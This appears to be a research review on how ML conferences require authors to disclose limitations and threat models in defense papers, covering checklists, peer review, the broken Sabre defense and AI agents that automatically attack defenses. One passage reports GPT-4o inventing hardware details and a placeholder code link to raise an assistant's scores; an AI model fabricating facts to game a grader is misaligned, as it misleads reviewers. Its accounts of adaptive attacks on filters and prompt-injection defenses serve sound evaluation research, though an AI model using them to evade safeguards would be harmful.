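|---|---|---|
| More papers have a limitations section | "Future work could consider further attacks." | A very large increase at two conferences |
| The sections are specific | "We tested only English prompts, on two open models." | Length and number of topics, but not specificity itself |
| The sections name the assumption that later fails | "We assume that attackers do not keep rewording a prompt after the filter blocks it." | Apparently nothing |

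### Nearly every paper now has the section

The best before-and-after evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), whose two leading conferences are ACL and EMNLP. A limitations section was optional at both until EMNLP made it mandatory for accepted papers in 2022 and ACL did the same in 2023. Thaeprasit and colleagues used software to search papers from 2020 to 2025 for the section. Before the rule, fewer than 10 percent of papers had one.

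| Conference under the rule | Accepted papers | Papers without a separate section | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2022 | 1,376 | 30 | 97.8% |
| ACL 2023 | 1,976 | 22 | 98.9% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 2,106 | 16 | 99.2% |
| ACL 2024 | 1,915 | 11 | 99.4% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,271 | 3 | 99.9% |
| ACL 2025 | 3,086 | 13 | 99.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,214 | 0 | 100% |

The software flagged 136 papers as lacking a limitations section, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The software had missed the section in 41 of them. Another 50 discussed limitations under a different heading, and the researchers found no such discussion in the remaining 45.

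The rule almost certainly caused this increase, since it is hard to think of anything else that would raise the share from under 10 percent to 97.8 percent so quickly. Disclosure may have increased less, however, because the study counted only separate limitations sections. It would miss a serious weakness that a 2020 paper admitted in its concluding section. More than half of the 95 papers that broke the rule still discussed their limitations somewhere. Before the rule, the share of papers that discussed limitations anywhere must have been higher than the share with a separate section, but nobody has measured it.

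### What authors put in the sections

Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the statements in all 16,067 sections into categories. Their final list has 40 kinds of limitation and 10 kinds of other statement, such as plans for future work. They tested the model on 150 papers that people had also labeled. Agreement among the people (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.644, and it was 0.647 with the model included as another coder, so the model agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other.

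Since the rule took effect, the median length of a limitations section has stayed between 138 and 150 words. The average number of different kinds of limitation per section rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, so authors now have roughly 46 words for each kind. Three quarters of them also mention future work, which leaves even fewer. Authors would struggle to explain in that space where a limitation arose, how it could affect the results and what they did about it.

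The content of limitations sections has also changed. Statements of scope, which describe what a paper deliberately leaves out, appeared in about 30 percent of sections in 2020 and more than 65 percent in 2025. The share of sections mentioning limits on the size or type of model tested rose from 1.3 to 17.5 percent, and the share mentioning languages left out rose from zero to 13.2 percent. However, fewer sections described methodological constraints, which are weaknesses built into the method itself. That decline is less certain, because the human coders agreed much less about methodological constraints (0.34) than about scope (0.64).

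The shift matters for defenses because a scope statement, such as "We tested only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters," describes the limits of the evidence, while a statement such as "The filter cannot read text that the attacker has encoded" describes how the defense will fail. Scope statements are still useful, since one about model size warns readers not to extend the findings to larger models.

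Some limitations sections comply with the rule without stating a limitation. In 2025, the model found no limitation in the sections of 90 papers (1.4 percent), while only 13 papers lacked a separate section. A manual check turned up sections that mention a limitation only as a plan for future work. For example, a defense paper might say "Testing against adaptive attacks remains an area for future work" without stating that its results don't cover such attacks.

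Authors also claim strong results just before a limitation more often than expected by chance. Thaeprasit and colleagues estimated the chance rate by shuffling the statements within each paper 2,000 times. Claims of strong results made up 17.5 percent of the non-limitation statements directly before a limitation, compared with 11.8 percent by chance. The pattern was clearest for admissions that a method performed worse than its rivals or only slightly better. A claim of strong results came directly before 23.3 percent of these admissions, compared with 9.1 percent by chance. The researchers call this a "preemptive buffer".

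They also caution that the order of statements doesn't reveal what authors intended. "Our filter blocks 98 percent of English prompts but only 60 percent of Welsh ones" is a clear disclosure, and readers need the good result to understand the bad one. The pattern would be more worrying if the good result were precise and the bad one vague, but the study didn't compare how precisely each was stated.

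Limitations sections also look similar across fields. The researchers compared 40 kinds of limitation across 29 research areas, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed significantly from the average. This could mean that authors write from a common template, but it is only weak evidence, because many kinds of limitation are rare and a strict statistical test will miss real differences in rare events.

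### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

Statements about scope became more common than statements about methodological constraints almost exactly when EMNLP introduced its rule. Thaeprasit and colleagues do not conclude that the rule caused the change, noting that researchers were adopting large language models at around the same time. A study of small models leaves more untested once much larger ones exist, so the number of papers that mention model size would probably have grown even without the rule.

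The comparison is also complicated by the fact that the early sections were voluntary. The conferences in the table above account for 15,808 of the 16,067 sections, which leaves only about 260 from before the rule. Suppose authors in 2021 mostly volunteered a section when their method had a serious design flaw, and didn't bother when its limitations were more ordinary. Once everyone had to write a section, the share describing design flaws would fall, even if every author were as candid as before. This could explain some of the decline in methodological constraints.

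The rise in the number of kinds of limitation may partly come from how the researchers counted. They used 18 categories for papers from 2020 to 2022, then added 19 more based on what the model found and used the longer list from 2023 onward. In their test, when human coders thought a statement needed a new category, the model put it in an existing one 35 percent of the time. Two different limitations in an early paper could therefore end up in the same category and count as one.

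The averages around the time of the rule fit this explanation. Limitations sections averaged 2.47 kinds of limitation at ACL 2022, just before the rule, and 2.49 at EMNLP 2022, the first conference under it. The researchers coded both sets of papers in the same round. The average rose to 2.89 at both conferences in 2023, when the longer list came into use. The ACL 2022 average is imprecise because it is based on only about 90 sections, but there is no sign here that the rule itself made authors list more kinds of limitation.

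A better test would compare a conference that adopted the rule, $A$, with a similar one that did not, $B$, over the same years:

$$\text{effect of the rule} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose scope statements rose from 30 to 65 percent of papers at conference $A$, which introduced the rule, and from 30 to 55 percent at conference $B$, which did not. The rule's estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, not 35, assuming the two conferences would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers would also have to count limitations stated anywhere in a paper, because counting only separate sections would compare papers that chose to include one with papers that were required to.

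### No category for attackers

None of the 40 kinds of limitation covers threat models, the attacker's knowledge or the lack of adaptive attacks. The closest is "Privacy and Security Risks", which the model found in 192 papers, or 1.2 percent. This category covers both the exposure of personal information and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and it explicitly includes weaknesses in watermarks and defenses. An unknown number of the 192 papers therefore concern only privacy.

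In 16 of the 80 cases where authors raised such a risk, they immediately described a step they had already taken to address it, about two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

Authors may still write about attackers, even though there is no category for them. The model would probably have classified a sentence such as "We did not test adaptive attacks" as a scope statement, because it fits that definition. In one example from Thaeprasit and colleagues, a paper's stated limitation is that the text its attack adds to a prompt may look unnatural, and the model put this under flaws in how models reason and generate text. Over four rounds, the model also suggested hundreds of new labels, most of which the researchers merged into broader categories. A label about attackers could have been among those merged.

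The 1.2 percent figure also isn't a disclosure rate for defenses, because most NLP papers don't involve an attacker. If 500 of the 16,067 papers proposed defenses, for instance, the 192 papers could include anywhere from none to 38 percent of them. The study shows that a rule can get nearly every author to write a limitations section, but it provides almost no evidence about what those sections contain in defense papers.

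Thaeprasit and colleagues have released the limitations sections and their labels, so other researchers could fairly easily pick out the papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection, unlearning and watermarks and read the limitations listed in each. To count threat models, they would still need the full papers, because threat models usually appear outside the limitations section.

### The NeurIPS checklist

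A checklist is a weaker requirement than a mandatory section, because authors can usually satisfy it by answering "no" and giving a reason. The NeurIPS checklist began as an effort to make experiments repeatable. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, AI researcher Joelle Pineau recounts helping to introduce a reproducibility checklist at the 2018 conference. In 2019 NeurIPS added it to the submission process, along with a policy on sharing code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as better standards for how researchers conduct, communicate and evaluate their work.

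NeurIPS added a question about limitations in 2021, when the organizers combined the reproducibility checklist with questions on ethics and social impact. The question in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) is "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that "yes" was generally better than "no" but that "no" was not a reason to reject a paper. Authors had to complete the checklist for review but could leave it out of the published version, so readers of a 2021 paper might never see the answers.

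The wording has changed little since then. The 2024 version asks, "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, reproduce all 15 questions from that year, and none of them asks for a threat model. The 2026 version has 16 questions, and none of those does either. Five of them come closest:

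| Item in the 2026 checklist | What it asks about | What a defense paper can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Whether the abstract and introduction match the results and mention important assumptions | The attacker, if the authors don't think of one as an assumption |
| Limitations | Strong assumptions, and what happens to the results if they don't hold | How an attacker might respond to the defense |
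| Theory | Every assumption behind a theorem | The assumptions behind an experiment |
| Broader impacts | Harm that the work could cause, including through misuse | Attacks on the defense itself |
| Safeguards | Precautions when releasing a model that people could misuse | Whether those precautions withstand attack |

The guidance on limitations is better than the checklist question it accompanies. NeurIPS tells authors that empirical results "often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated", and asks how someone might violate those assumptions in practice. Read literally, this covers the main problem with many defense papers, including the k-Winners-Take-All paper, which assumed that its test attacks were the strongest available.

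But the examples in the guidance steer authors toward accidental failures, such as noise in the data, facial recognition in poor light and speech recognition that fails on technical jargon. Someone who has built a jailbreak filter could follow these examples closely, write about long prompts and rare languages, and answer "yes" on the checklist without mentioning an attacker.

NeurIPS now rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, and it publishes the answers with the final paper. On the limitations question, "no" means that the authors know of limitations but don't discuss them, and "not applicable" means that the paper has none. Few defense papers could honestly answer "not applicable", since no set of experiments covers every attack.

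NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section but doesn't require one. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, Predoi (2026) examined 78 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024 and found the section in 48 of them (62 percent). The annotators identified 137 stated limitations in those 48 papers, an average of nearly three per paper, but only 17 in the other 30. One of those 30 papers contained two, so at least 14 stated no limitation that the annotators recognized, three years after NeurIPS added a question about limitations to its checklist.

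The sample is small and curated, and the annotators, who were not specialists in every topic, had to judge what counts as a limitation. Even so, the gap suggests that authors who don't write a separate limitations section often leave limitations out altogether. It doesn't show whether the checklist helped, because there is no matching count from before 2021. A mandatory section also might not have made the 30 papers more informative, since their authors could have filled it with plans for future work.

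### The ACL checklist

NLP conferences also adopted checklists. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, which the North American NLP conference used in 2021, asks about code, computing equipment, running time and other experimental details. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced a broader version for 2022, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. That version is now part of the submission form at ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL and related conferences.

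The first question on the ACL Rolling Review checklist has the same wording as the NeurIPS question from 2021. ACL Rolling Review also asks authors about strong assumptions and what would happen if those assumptions failed. It adds languages to the NeurIPS examples of narrow testing, so authors should consider whether they tried a method on only a few datasets or languages, or ran it only a few times.

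This wording is another reason not to credit the mandatory section with the increase in scope statements. The checklist also prompts authors to write such statements, and it arrived in the same year as the EMNLP rule, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate any effects they had.

The ACL checklist has no item on threat models. It mentions adversarial attacks once, as an example of a security consideration in a question about the work's potential risks. Authors could use that question to discuss people who might attack their system, but they could also answer it fully by describing how criminals might misuse a text generator. Either way, they don't have to state what an attacker knows or how many attempts an attacker gets.

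Both checklists include a reminder for authors to state which version of a model or dataset they used, a detail that security papers often leave out.

The ACL checklist gives authors more freedom than the mandatory limitations section. It allows them to discuss limitations in the conclusion, or to answer "no" with a justification. ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions only if they systematically fail to provide either the information or a reason for leaving it out. The section rule is easier to enforce because it requires a visible heading. This probably explains why compliance rose to nearly 100 percent, but a reviewer can confirm that the heading is there without reading the section.

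### An AI assistant for the checklist

Comparing checklist answers with the paper can make them more meaningful. In 2024, NeurIPS offered authors an optional assistant that did this before submission. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant gave GPT-4 the authors' answer, their justification, the official guidelines and the paper, and GPT-4 wrote suggestions and a score. Only the authors saw the results, so they played no part in acceptance decisions.

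Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, and Goldberg and colleagues received 78 responses to a follow-up survey. More than 70 percent of respondents found the assistant useful, and more than 70 percent said they would revise their paper or checklist. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 said the assistant was too strict. Authors chose whether to use the assistant and whether to answer the survey, so these figures probably overstate how popular it would be if everyone had to use it.

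What authors did is more informative than what they planned to do. In 40 cases, they submitted a paper to the assistant twice, which let the researchers compare the two checklists:

| Change between the two submissions | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed at least one answer, for example from "not applicable" to "yes" | 22 of 40 |
| Changed at least one justification | 39 of 40 |
| Changed more than six of the 15 justifications | 35 of the 39 |

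NeurIPS (2024) reported that the new justification was over twice as long as the old one more than half the time. In the survey, 35 respondents described specific changes they planned to make, such as adding details about experiments, datasets or computing resources.

These numbers mostly measure changes to the checklist, not to the paper. An author can double the length of a justification without adding to the limitations section. The trial also had no comparison group, and authors often revise heavily just before a deadline, so Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused the changes. The trial didn't measure whether the papers stated more limitations, or more important ones.

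The researchers then tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. It had three rounds for each paper, the same number that real authors were allowed, and kept the version with the best score. Scores improved on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases GPT-4o invented facts. The assistant accepted a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for code that didn't exist.

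This is in effect an adaptive attack on the assistant, and the researchers specify the attacker well. The attacker wants a better score, sees the assistant's feedback, can rewrite only the justifications and gets three attempts. The result matters little if only authors use the tool, since they would mislead only themselves. It would matter a great deal if a conference used the scores to reject papers.

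Newer models would probably catch an invented hardware description more often than GPT-4 did. But an assistant that checks answers to the checklist's 15 questions won't flag a missing threat model if none of the questions covers threat models.

Models can already reliably check whether a paper has a limitations section. In Predoi's tests, Gemini 3 Flash did this correctly for all 78 papers. It was much worse at identifying the limitations. From the 48 papers with a section, it extracted 50 passages that the annotators had not marked as limitations, often because it treated plans for future work as limitations. A conference could automate the check for a heading, but it would still need people to judge whether the text under it states any limitations.

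### Naming the assumption that later fails

Nobody appears to have measured whether a mandatory limitations section or a checklist makes authors more likely to name the assumption that later fails. Researchers would need to collect broken defenses published before and after a rule took effect and compare each break with the limitations stated in the original paper. They would also need to allow each defense the same number of years after publication. Otherwise, newer defenses would look better because other researchers had had less time to break them.

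Papers sometimes name a defense's weakness in advance. StruQ reported that a gradient-based attack still beat its defense more than half the time, while k-Winners-Take-All didn't mention attacks that query the network. The difference can't be attributed to a conference rule, and a few hand-picked cases don't establish a trend.

A disclosure rule is more likely to reveal weaknesses that authors know about than ones they haven't noticed. If authors would rather not mention a known weakness, a direct question forces them to disclose it, give a reason for not doing so, or lie. If they haven't noticed the weakness, they can honestly answer that they have described all the limitations they know of. A more specific question might help with both problems. For example, "What is the strongest attack you designed against your own defense, and how long did you run it?" would prompt some authors who hadn't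 designed an attack to do so.

NeurIPS (2026) already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so its organizers could test a question about threat models by adding it for a random half of the authors who propose defenses and then comparing the papers. About 100 papers in each half would be enough to detect a large improvement. They would know within a year whether the question leads more authors to describe their attackers. Learning whether authors also name the right assumptions would take longer, because other researchers would first have to break the defenses.

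## Peer review, evaluation guidelines and corrections after a break

Reviewers can ask for a threat model even when no checklist requires one. They can also reject a paper because its authors disclosed what their defense doesn't cover, which gives other authors a reason to disclose fewer limitations.

### How review can reward leaving things out

Just after helping to break thirteen image defenses, Carlini (2020) complained in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the only way to get a defense accepted was apparently to claim that it works under all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy. Carlini wrote that good papers with more restricted threat models existed, but conferences never accepted them. Since nearly every claim to withstand all attackers is false, this kind of reviewing would favor false claims.

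The essay gives two other causes. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 defense papers, more than the few qualified reviewers could handle, so some weak papers got in by luck. Authors also have little reason to attack their own defense seriously, because breaking it would turn six months of work into a negative result that they can't publish.

The claim about threat models is too strong if taken literally. In 2018, ICLR accepted one defense that claimed only black-box security and another that claimed only 16 percent accuracy under attack. A weaker version, that a narrow claim lowers a paper's chances, could still be true. Testing that requires both accepted and rejected papers, which ICLR makes available. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, with their reviews and decisions.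 They didn't look at threat models, but someone could classify the defense papers in the same records by how broad their claims are and compare acceptance rates.

Their results do show how much a bad impression can cost. Among papers with borderline scores, ICLR accepted 32.6 percent of those whose reviews were mostly neutral in tone and 18.8 percent of those whose reviews were mostly negative. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a weakness always turns neutral reviews negative, while reviewers notice a hidden weakness only one time in five. An author who admits it has an 18.8 percent chance of acceptance. An author who hides it has a chance of

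$$0.2 \times 18.8 + 0.8 \times 32.6 \approx 30 \text{ percent}$$

The real penalty is probably smaller, because admitting one weakness rarely changes the tone of every review, and negative reviews often reflect real faults. But hiding a weakness still improves a paper's chances whenever reviewers would penalize that weakness and often fail to find it themselves.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" StruQ reported that one attack still beat its defense 58 percent of the time. A reviewer who would have accepted the paper without that test shouldn't reject it because of the result.

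### What authors admit and what reviewers add

For *REAL ML*, Smith and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed four more, and over half raised the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said that "not mentioning enough limitations is grounds for rejection", but that mentioning too many is as well. This researcher disclosed only a few known limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four. Two junior researchers said their advisors had told them they listed too many.

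One participant said that researchers want to overemphasize how widely their results apply, "even if it isn't necessarily true", because reviewers prefer general results. A defense paper that did this would imply protection against more attackers than it tested.

Smith and colleagues recruited most of the participants through social media, and people who volunteer for a study of limitations may worry about limitations more than others do. The interviews are good evidence that some authors leave out limitations they know about, but not that reviewers would have rejected a version that included them.

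Published reviews can also show what authors leave out. In *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract limitations from papers and, for 2,802 NeurIPS papers, from their reviews. They extracted an average of eight limitations from a paper and ten from its reviews. They write that reviewers often raise points the authors don't mention, but they don't report how much the two lists overlap. For a paper with eight limitations in its text and ten in its reviews, the reviewers could have added anywhere from two to ten new ones.

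The counts are also hard to interpret. Three annotators checked 100 of the extracted items and judged that 92 to 98 percent came from the source text, but this doesn't establish that each item was a limitation. Predoi's annotators found only about three limitations per paper in NeurIPS papers with a limitations section, so the model probably split the text into smaller items or used a looser definition of a limitation. Reviewers' lists can also include complaints about unclear writing or missing comparisons, and each list combines several people's comments. A more useful study would cover only defense papers and record whether the authors, the reviewers or neither had named the assumption that later failed.

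### The 2019 guidelines as a procedure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, gives the most detailed advice for authors and reviewers of image defenses. It sorts its checklist by severity. The severe flaws, which can invalidate a paper's whole claim, include not stating a precise threat model, not running adaptive attacks and not releasing code. Less severe flaws include not running gradient-free attacks and not trying random noise.

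An author following the guide first explains why the research matters, because stopping a real attacker requires a different threat model from measuring how far machine vision lags behind human vision. The author then specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and justifies anything the defender keeps secret. Next, the author considers what attack could defeat the defense. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' developers tuned those settings against older defenses.

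Reviewers can check some of these steps by reading and others only by running code.

| Step | What the author should report | What a reviewer can check from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Define the attacker | Goal, knowledge and capabilities | Whether all three are there and fit the paper's claim |
| Attack the defense | Attacks designed for it, with all settings | Whether the paper describes such an attack, but not whether a better one exists |
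| Test the attacks | Many-step attacks beat single-step ones, and larger changes succeed more often | Everything, if the tables include these results |
| Test an extreme case | With very large changes, accuracy falls to the level of guessing | Everything, if the paper reports large enough changes |
| Check that the search had finished | Doubling the number of steps doesn't help the attack | Only the settings that the authors chose to report |
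| Compare with earlier defenses | Their results, and reasons for any difference from earlier reports | Only with knowledge of the field, including which defenses others have broken |
| Release materials | Code, the trained model and a script that runs the defense | Whether a link exists, but not whether the code matches the paper |

The threat model is the easiest item to check, since a reviewer can see that it's missing without a computer or much expertise. Code takes the most work to check. In the 2018 re-test of ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, and few reviewers could do that for every paper.

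Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist to pass or fail a paper. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could satisfy all of them, while Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, doesn't satisfy every one.

They also describe how other researchers can misuse a threat model. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test of detectors included an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this weak attacker. By 2019 they regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked researchers to stop citing their paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

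Adaptive evaluation became much more common around the time of the guide, but this doesn't show the guide was responsible. By Tramèr's estimates, the share of image defenses tested this way was already rising before the guide appeared in February 2019, and it rose no faster afterward. The 2018 re-test had embarrassed several teams and would have made others more careful even without a checklist. To separate the effects, researchers would need to know which authors and reviewers had used the guide, or compare the field with a similar one the guide didn't reach.

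### Are the assumed attackers too strong?

Under the guide, authors should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense, but some researchers think this kind of assumption is too extreme. For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked who can access a system's training data, model and outputs, and compared the answers with what researchers assume in six kinds of attack.

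All six kinds of attack were possible in at least some companies, but researchers often overestimated the attacker's access. Those who study poisoning assume that outsiders can alter a larger share of the training data than companies usually allow, and those who study black-box evasion assume too many queries. The survey measured access by outsiders, so its results are less informative about employees, and Grosse and colleagues note that real systems may be more exposed than the results suggest. They also note that some attacks work on a small budget, so companies still need defenses.

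Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame peer review more directly. They argue that repeated breaks have made reviewers so skeptical that a defense has to be almost perfect to get published. Reviewers suspect a weak evaluation even without evidence of one, and the review period is too short for authors to run enough new tests to satisfy them, but reviewers treat attack papers leniently.

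Eykholt and colleagues use the example of an attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, has full access to the detection model and knows much of the access log. They calculate that 30 percent of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day for seven days would observe about 140. Someone with enough access to know the other requests could probably bypass the detector. The example is persuasive, but it comes from a single paper, and they describe that paper as typical without showing how they chose it.

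Carlini and Eykholt et al. both think reviewers demand too much protection against too many attackers, but they disagree about the result. Carlini sees bad defenses being accepted, while Eykholt et al. see useful ones being rejected. Both can happen at once if some reviewers can't spot a weak evaluation and others assume every evaluation is weak.

The harder disagreement is about what a defender may rely on. Eykholt and colleagues want credit for protections around the model, such as software that detects an unusual burst of queries. This is compatible with the 2019 guide if a paper states the protection as a limit on the attacker's capabilities. For example, a paper could say that its monitoring blocks an account after 500 suspicious queries and assume that the attacker has ten accounts. Others could then test the defense with a budget of 5,000 such queries. But a paper couldn't assume that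 real attackers won't know about its filter, because under the guide a defense can't depend on keeping its design secret.

Someone who wants research to assume weaker attackers therefore needs a stated threat model at least as much as someone who wants stronger attackers. Without it, a reviewer can't tell a sensible defense for a monitored system from a poor, barely tested one.

### Sabre: one defense and four versions of its code

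Sabre filters noise out of an input before it reaches a classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it in 2024. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent, with input changes of up to 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's accuracy to zero by changing one line of the evaluation code.

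Reviewers could have seen several signs of trouble in the paper itself. Sabre appeared to keep about 93 percent accuracy when an attacker could move every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture gray. Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out the same impossible kind of result in another defense four years earlier. On recordings of spoken commands, Sabre had 83.6 percent accuracy with no attack and 95.7 percent under one. That can't be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker is always free to leave a recording unchanged:

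$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big] \qquad \text{because } 0 \in \Delta$$

Carlini had GPT-4 identify both problems by giving it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot and telling it which part to examine.

Other problems were visible only in the code or in correspondence. The paper described Sabre as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but its authors told Carlini that by "adaptive attacks" they meant AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. They also said they intended Sabre to withstand only the attacks considered in the paper. The paper did not state either of these assumptions.

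The underlying fault was evaluation code that replaced the defense's useful gradient with a poor estimate. The authors acknowledged that accuracy fell to zero after Carlini removed that code, and then changed the defense.

| Version of the code | What Sabre's authors changed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | | Removed the poor gradient estimate | 0% |
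| Second | Added a step that rounds pixel values | Used a better estimate of the gradient through the rounding | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
| Third, May 2024 | About 300 lines, including stricter rounding | Ignored the rounding while searching for harmful changes | 0% |
| Fourth, June 2024 | Removed the rounding | Reversed the direction of the search | 4% |

The paper hadn't described the rounding. According to Carlini, the authors first said the rounding had always been part of the defense but was too minor to mention, and later said the paper's experiments used the fourth version, which has no rounding. These two statements contradict each other. Carlini also found that the fourth version had 100 percent accuracy under the original attack, although the paper reported 93 percent.

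Carlini's paper includes a response from Sabre's authors to the criticisms, though it does not cover all four breaks. They objected to using a language model to judge research. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre's stronger filtering of noisier inputs. They accepted the theoretical point about very large changes but said it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". They also said that designing an attack specifically for Sabre was outside the paper's scope and that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients.

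The claim fails despite these answers. Nobody has to search for a plain gray picture. Stronger filtering might explain why Sabre handles noisy recordings well, but its errors on clean recordings still count against it. As Carlini replied, an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a threat model that allows gradient attacks can't exclude attacks that don't use gradients. The first break used gradients and was the authors' own attack with one line corrected, so it falls within even the narrow threat model they gave afterward.

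Carlini thinks reviewers would rather accept a paper that claims near-perfect accuracy than one that claims a small improvement. Sabre fits that explanation, but one paper can't show how often reviewers favor bold claims.

### What gets corrected

Authors often accept that an attack on their defense works, as nearly all the teams in the 2020 re-test did, but the published paper may stay unchanged. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) states that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper and can't force authors to withdraw it. Authors seldom withdraw papers voluntarily, even after acknowledging a mistake. Journals, however, can publish corrections and retract papers.

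One of their examples is a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022, which claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in the original data. Carlini and others replied that the method was no more private than a simple baseline, and that one of the paper's proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

Readers may never see such a reply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a critique of a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples, published in the online journal Distill, had 2 percent as many citations as the paper itself. The comparison is limited because the original paper didn't propose a defense and most critiques attract fewer citations than their targets. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they rely partly on anecdotes because little research exists.

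Broken defenses can stay in use as baselines. The Sabre paper, for example, compared Sabre with ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020. The Sabre team told Carlini that they knew about the break, but they didn't mention it in the paper or try a similar attack on Sabre. They answered that ME-Net resembles Sabre and does well "when evaluated as proposed in the original paper". A reader who didn't know about the break would have thought Sabre was beating a working defense.

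Nobody seems to have counted how often papers repeat a defense's original accuracy after it has been broken, although a count would be fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues report that later work has shown more than thirty published image defenses to be ineffective. Researchers could collect the papers that cite each defense after its break and record whether they repeat the original accuracy, give the corrected figure or mention the break. Public rankings such as RobustBench already avoid the problem for the models they list by replacing the old figure when a stronger attack succeeds.

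Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences review and publish refutations in a separate track, with the criticized authors taking part in the review. They argue that this is more practical than trying to prevent every mistake. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, while a critic can spend months on one paper. The track would also give researchers a reason to write refutations, which earn them little credit now.

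### Published reviews and working code

ICLR publishes reviews, authors' replies and the reasons for each decision, so a reader can see whether a reviewer asked about the attacker and how the authors responded. It also allows public comments, although Schaeffer and colleagues say that few people see them and that they carry little weight.

It is less clear whether openness makes reviews better. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used language models to score one review of each accepted paper at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The NeurIPS reviews contained more incorrect statements, about one extra for every 1.8 reviews. But the ICLR reviews contained slightly more unsupported statements, and the two conferences also differ in ways other than openness.

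NeurIPS has had a code-sharing policy since 2019, but shared code may not run. While building AutoAdvExBench, a collection of image defenses for AI systems to attack, Carlini and colleagues gathered 211 varied defense papers with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they got the code running for only 46 (22 percent). Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, and they stress that they aren't calling the other papers wrong. A reviewer with less time would probably get fewer running. A working copy of the code at the time of review would help more than a link that stops working a few years later.

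### Automated re-testing

If AI agents could attack each defense when it is submitted, reviewers wouldn't have to. In the version of AutoAdvExBench published at ICML in 2025, Carlini and colleagues raised the share of real defenses broken from 21 to 30 percent with a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and to 37 percent by combining several agents. The agents broke 87 percent of the simplified defenses written as exercises. Newer models would probably do better on both sets of defenses.

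In the first version, from March 2025, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so money isn't the obstacle. An agent had to run the defense, obtain a usable gradient, try a one-step attack and then try a longer one. The best model at the time ran 31 of the 51 real implementations and successfully attacked 11. Many defenses therefore went unbroken because the agent couldn't work with their code. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

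A successful attack is strong evidence that a defense is breakable, because anyone can check the altered images. Carlini and colleagues caution, however, that they may have run some defenses with poor settings. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defense is sound. Suppose that 90 of 100 submitted defenses are breakable and the agents break 37. Of the remaining 63, 53 are still breakable, so a reviewer who passed all 63 would be wrong about 84 percent of them.

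Researchers are building similar tools for language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defense should at least withstand such attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection with an attacker that adapts to each defense but can only send queries. Across ten defenses and five models, it finds that static benchmarks often overestimate protection.

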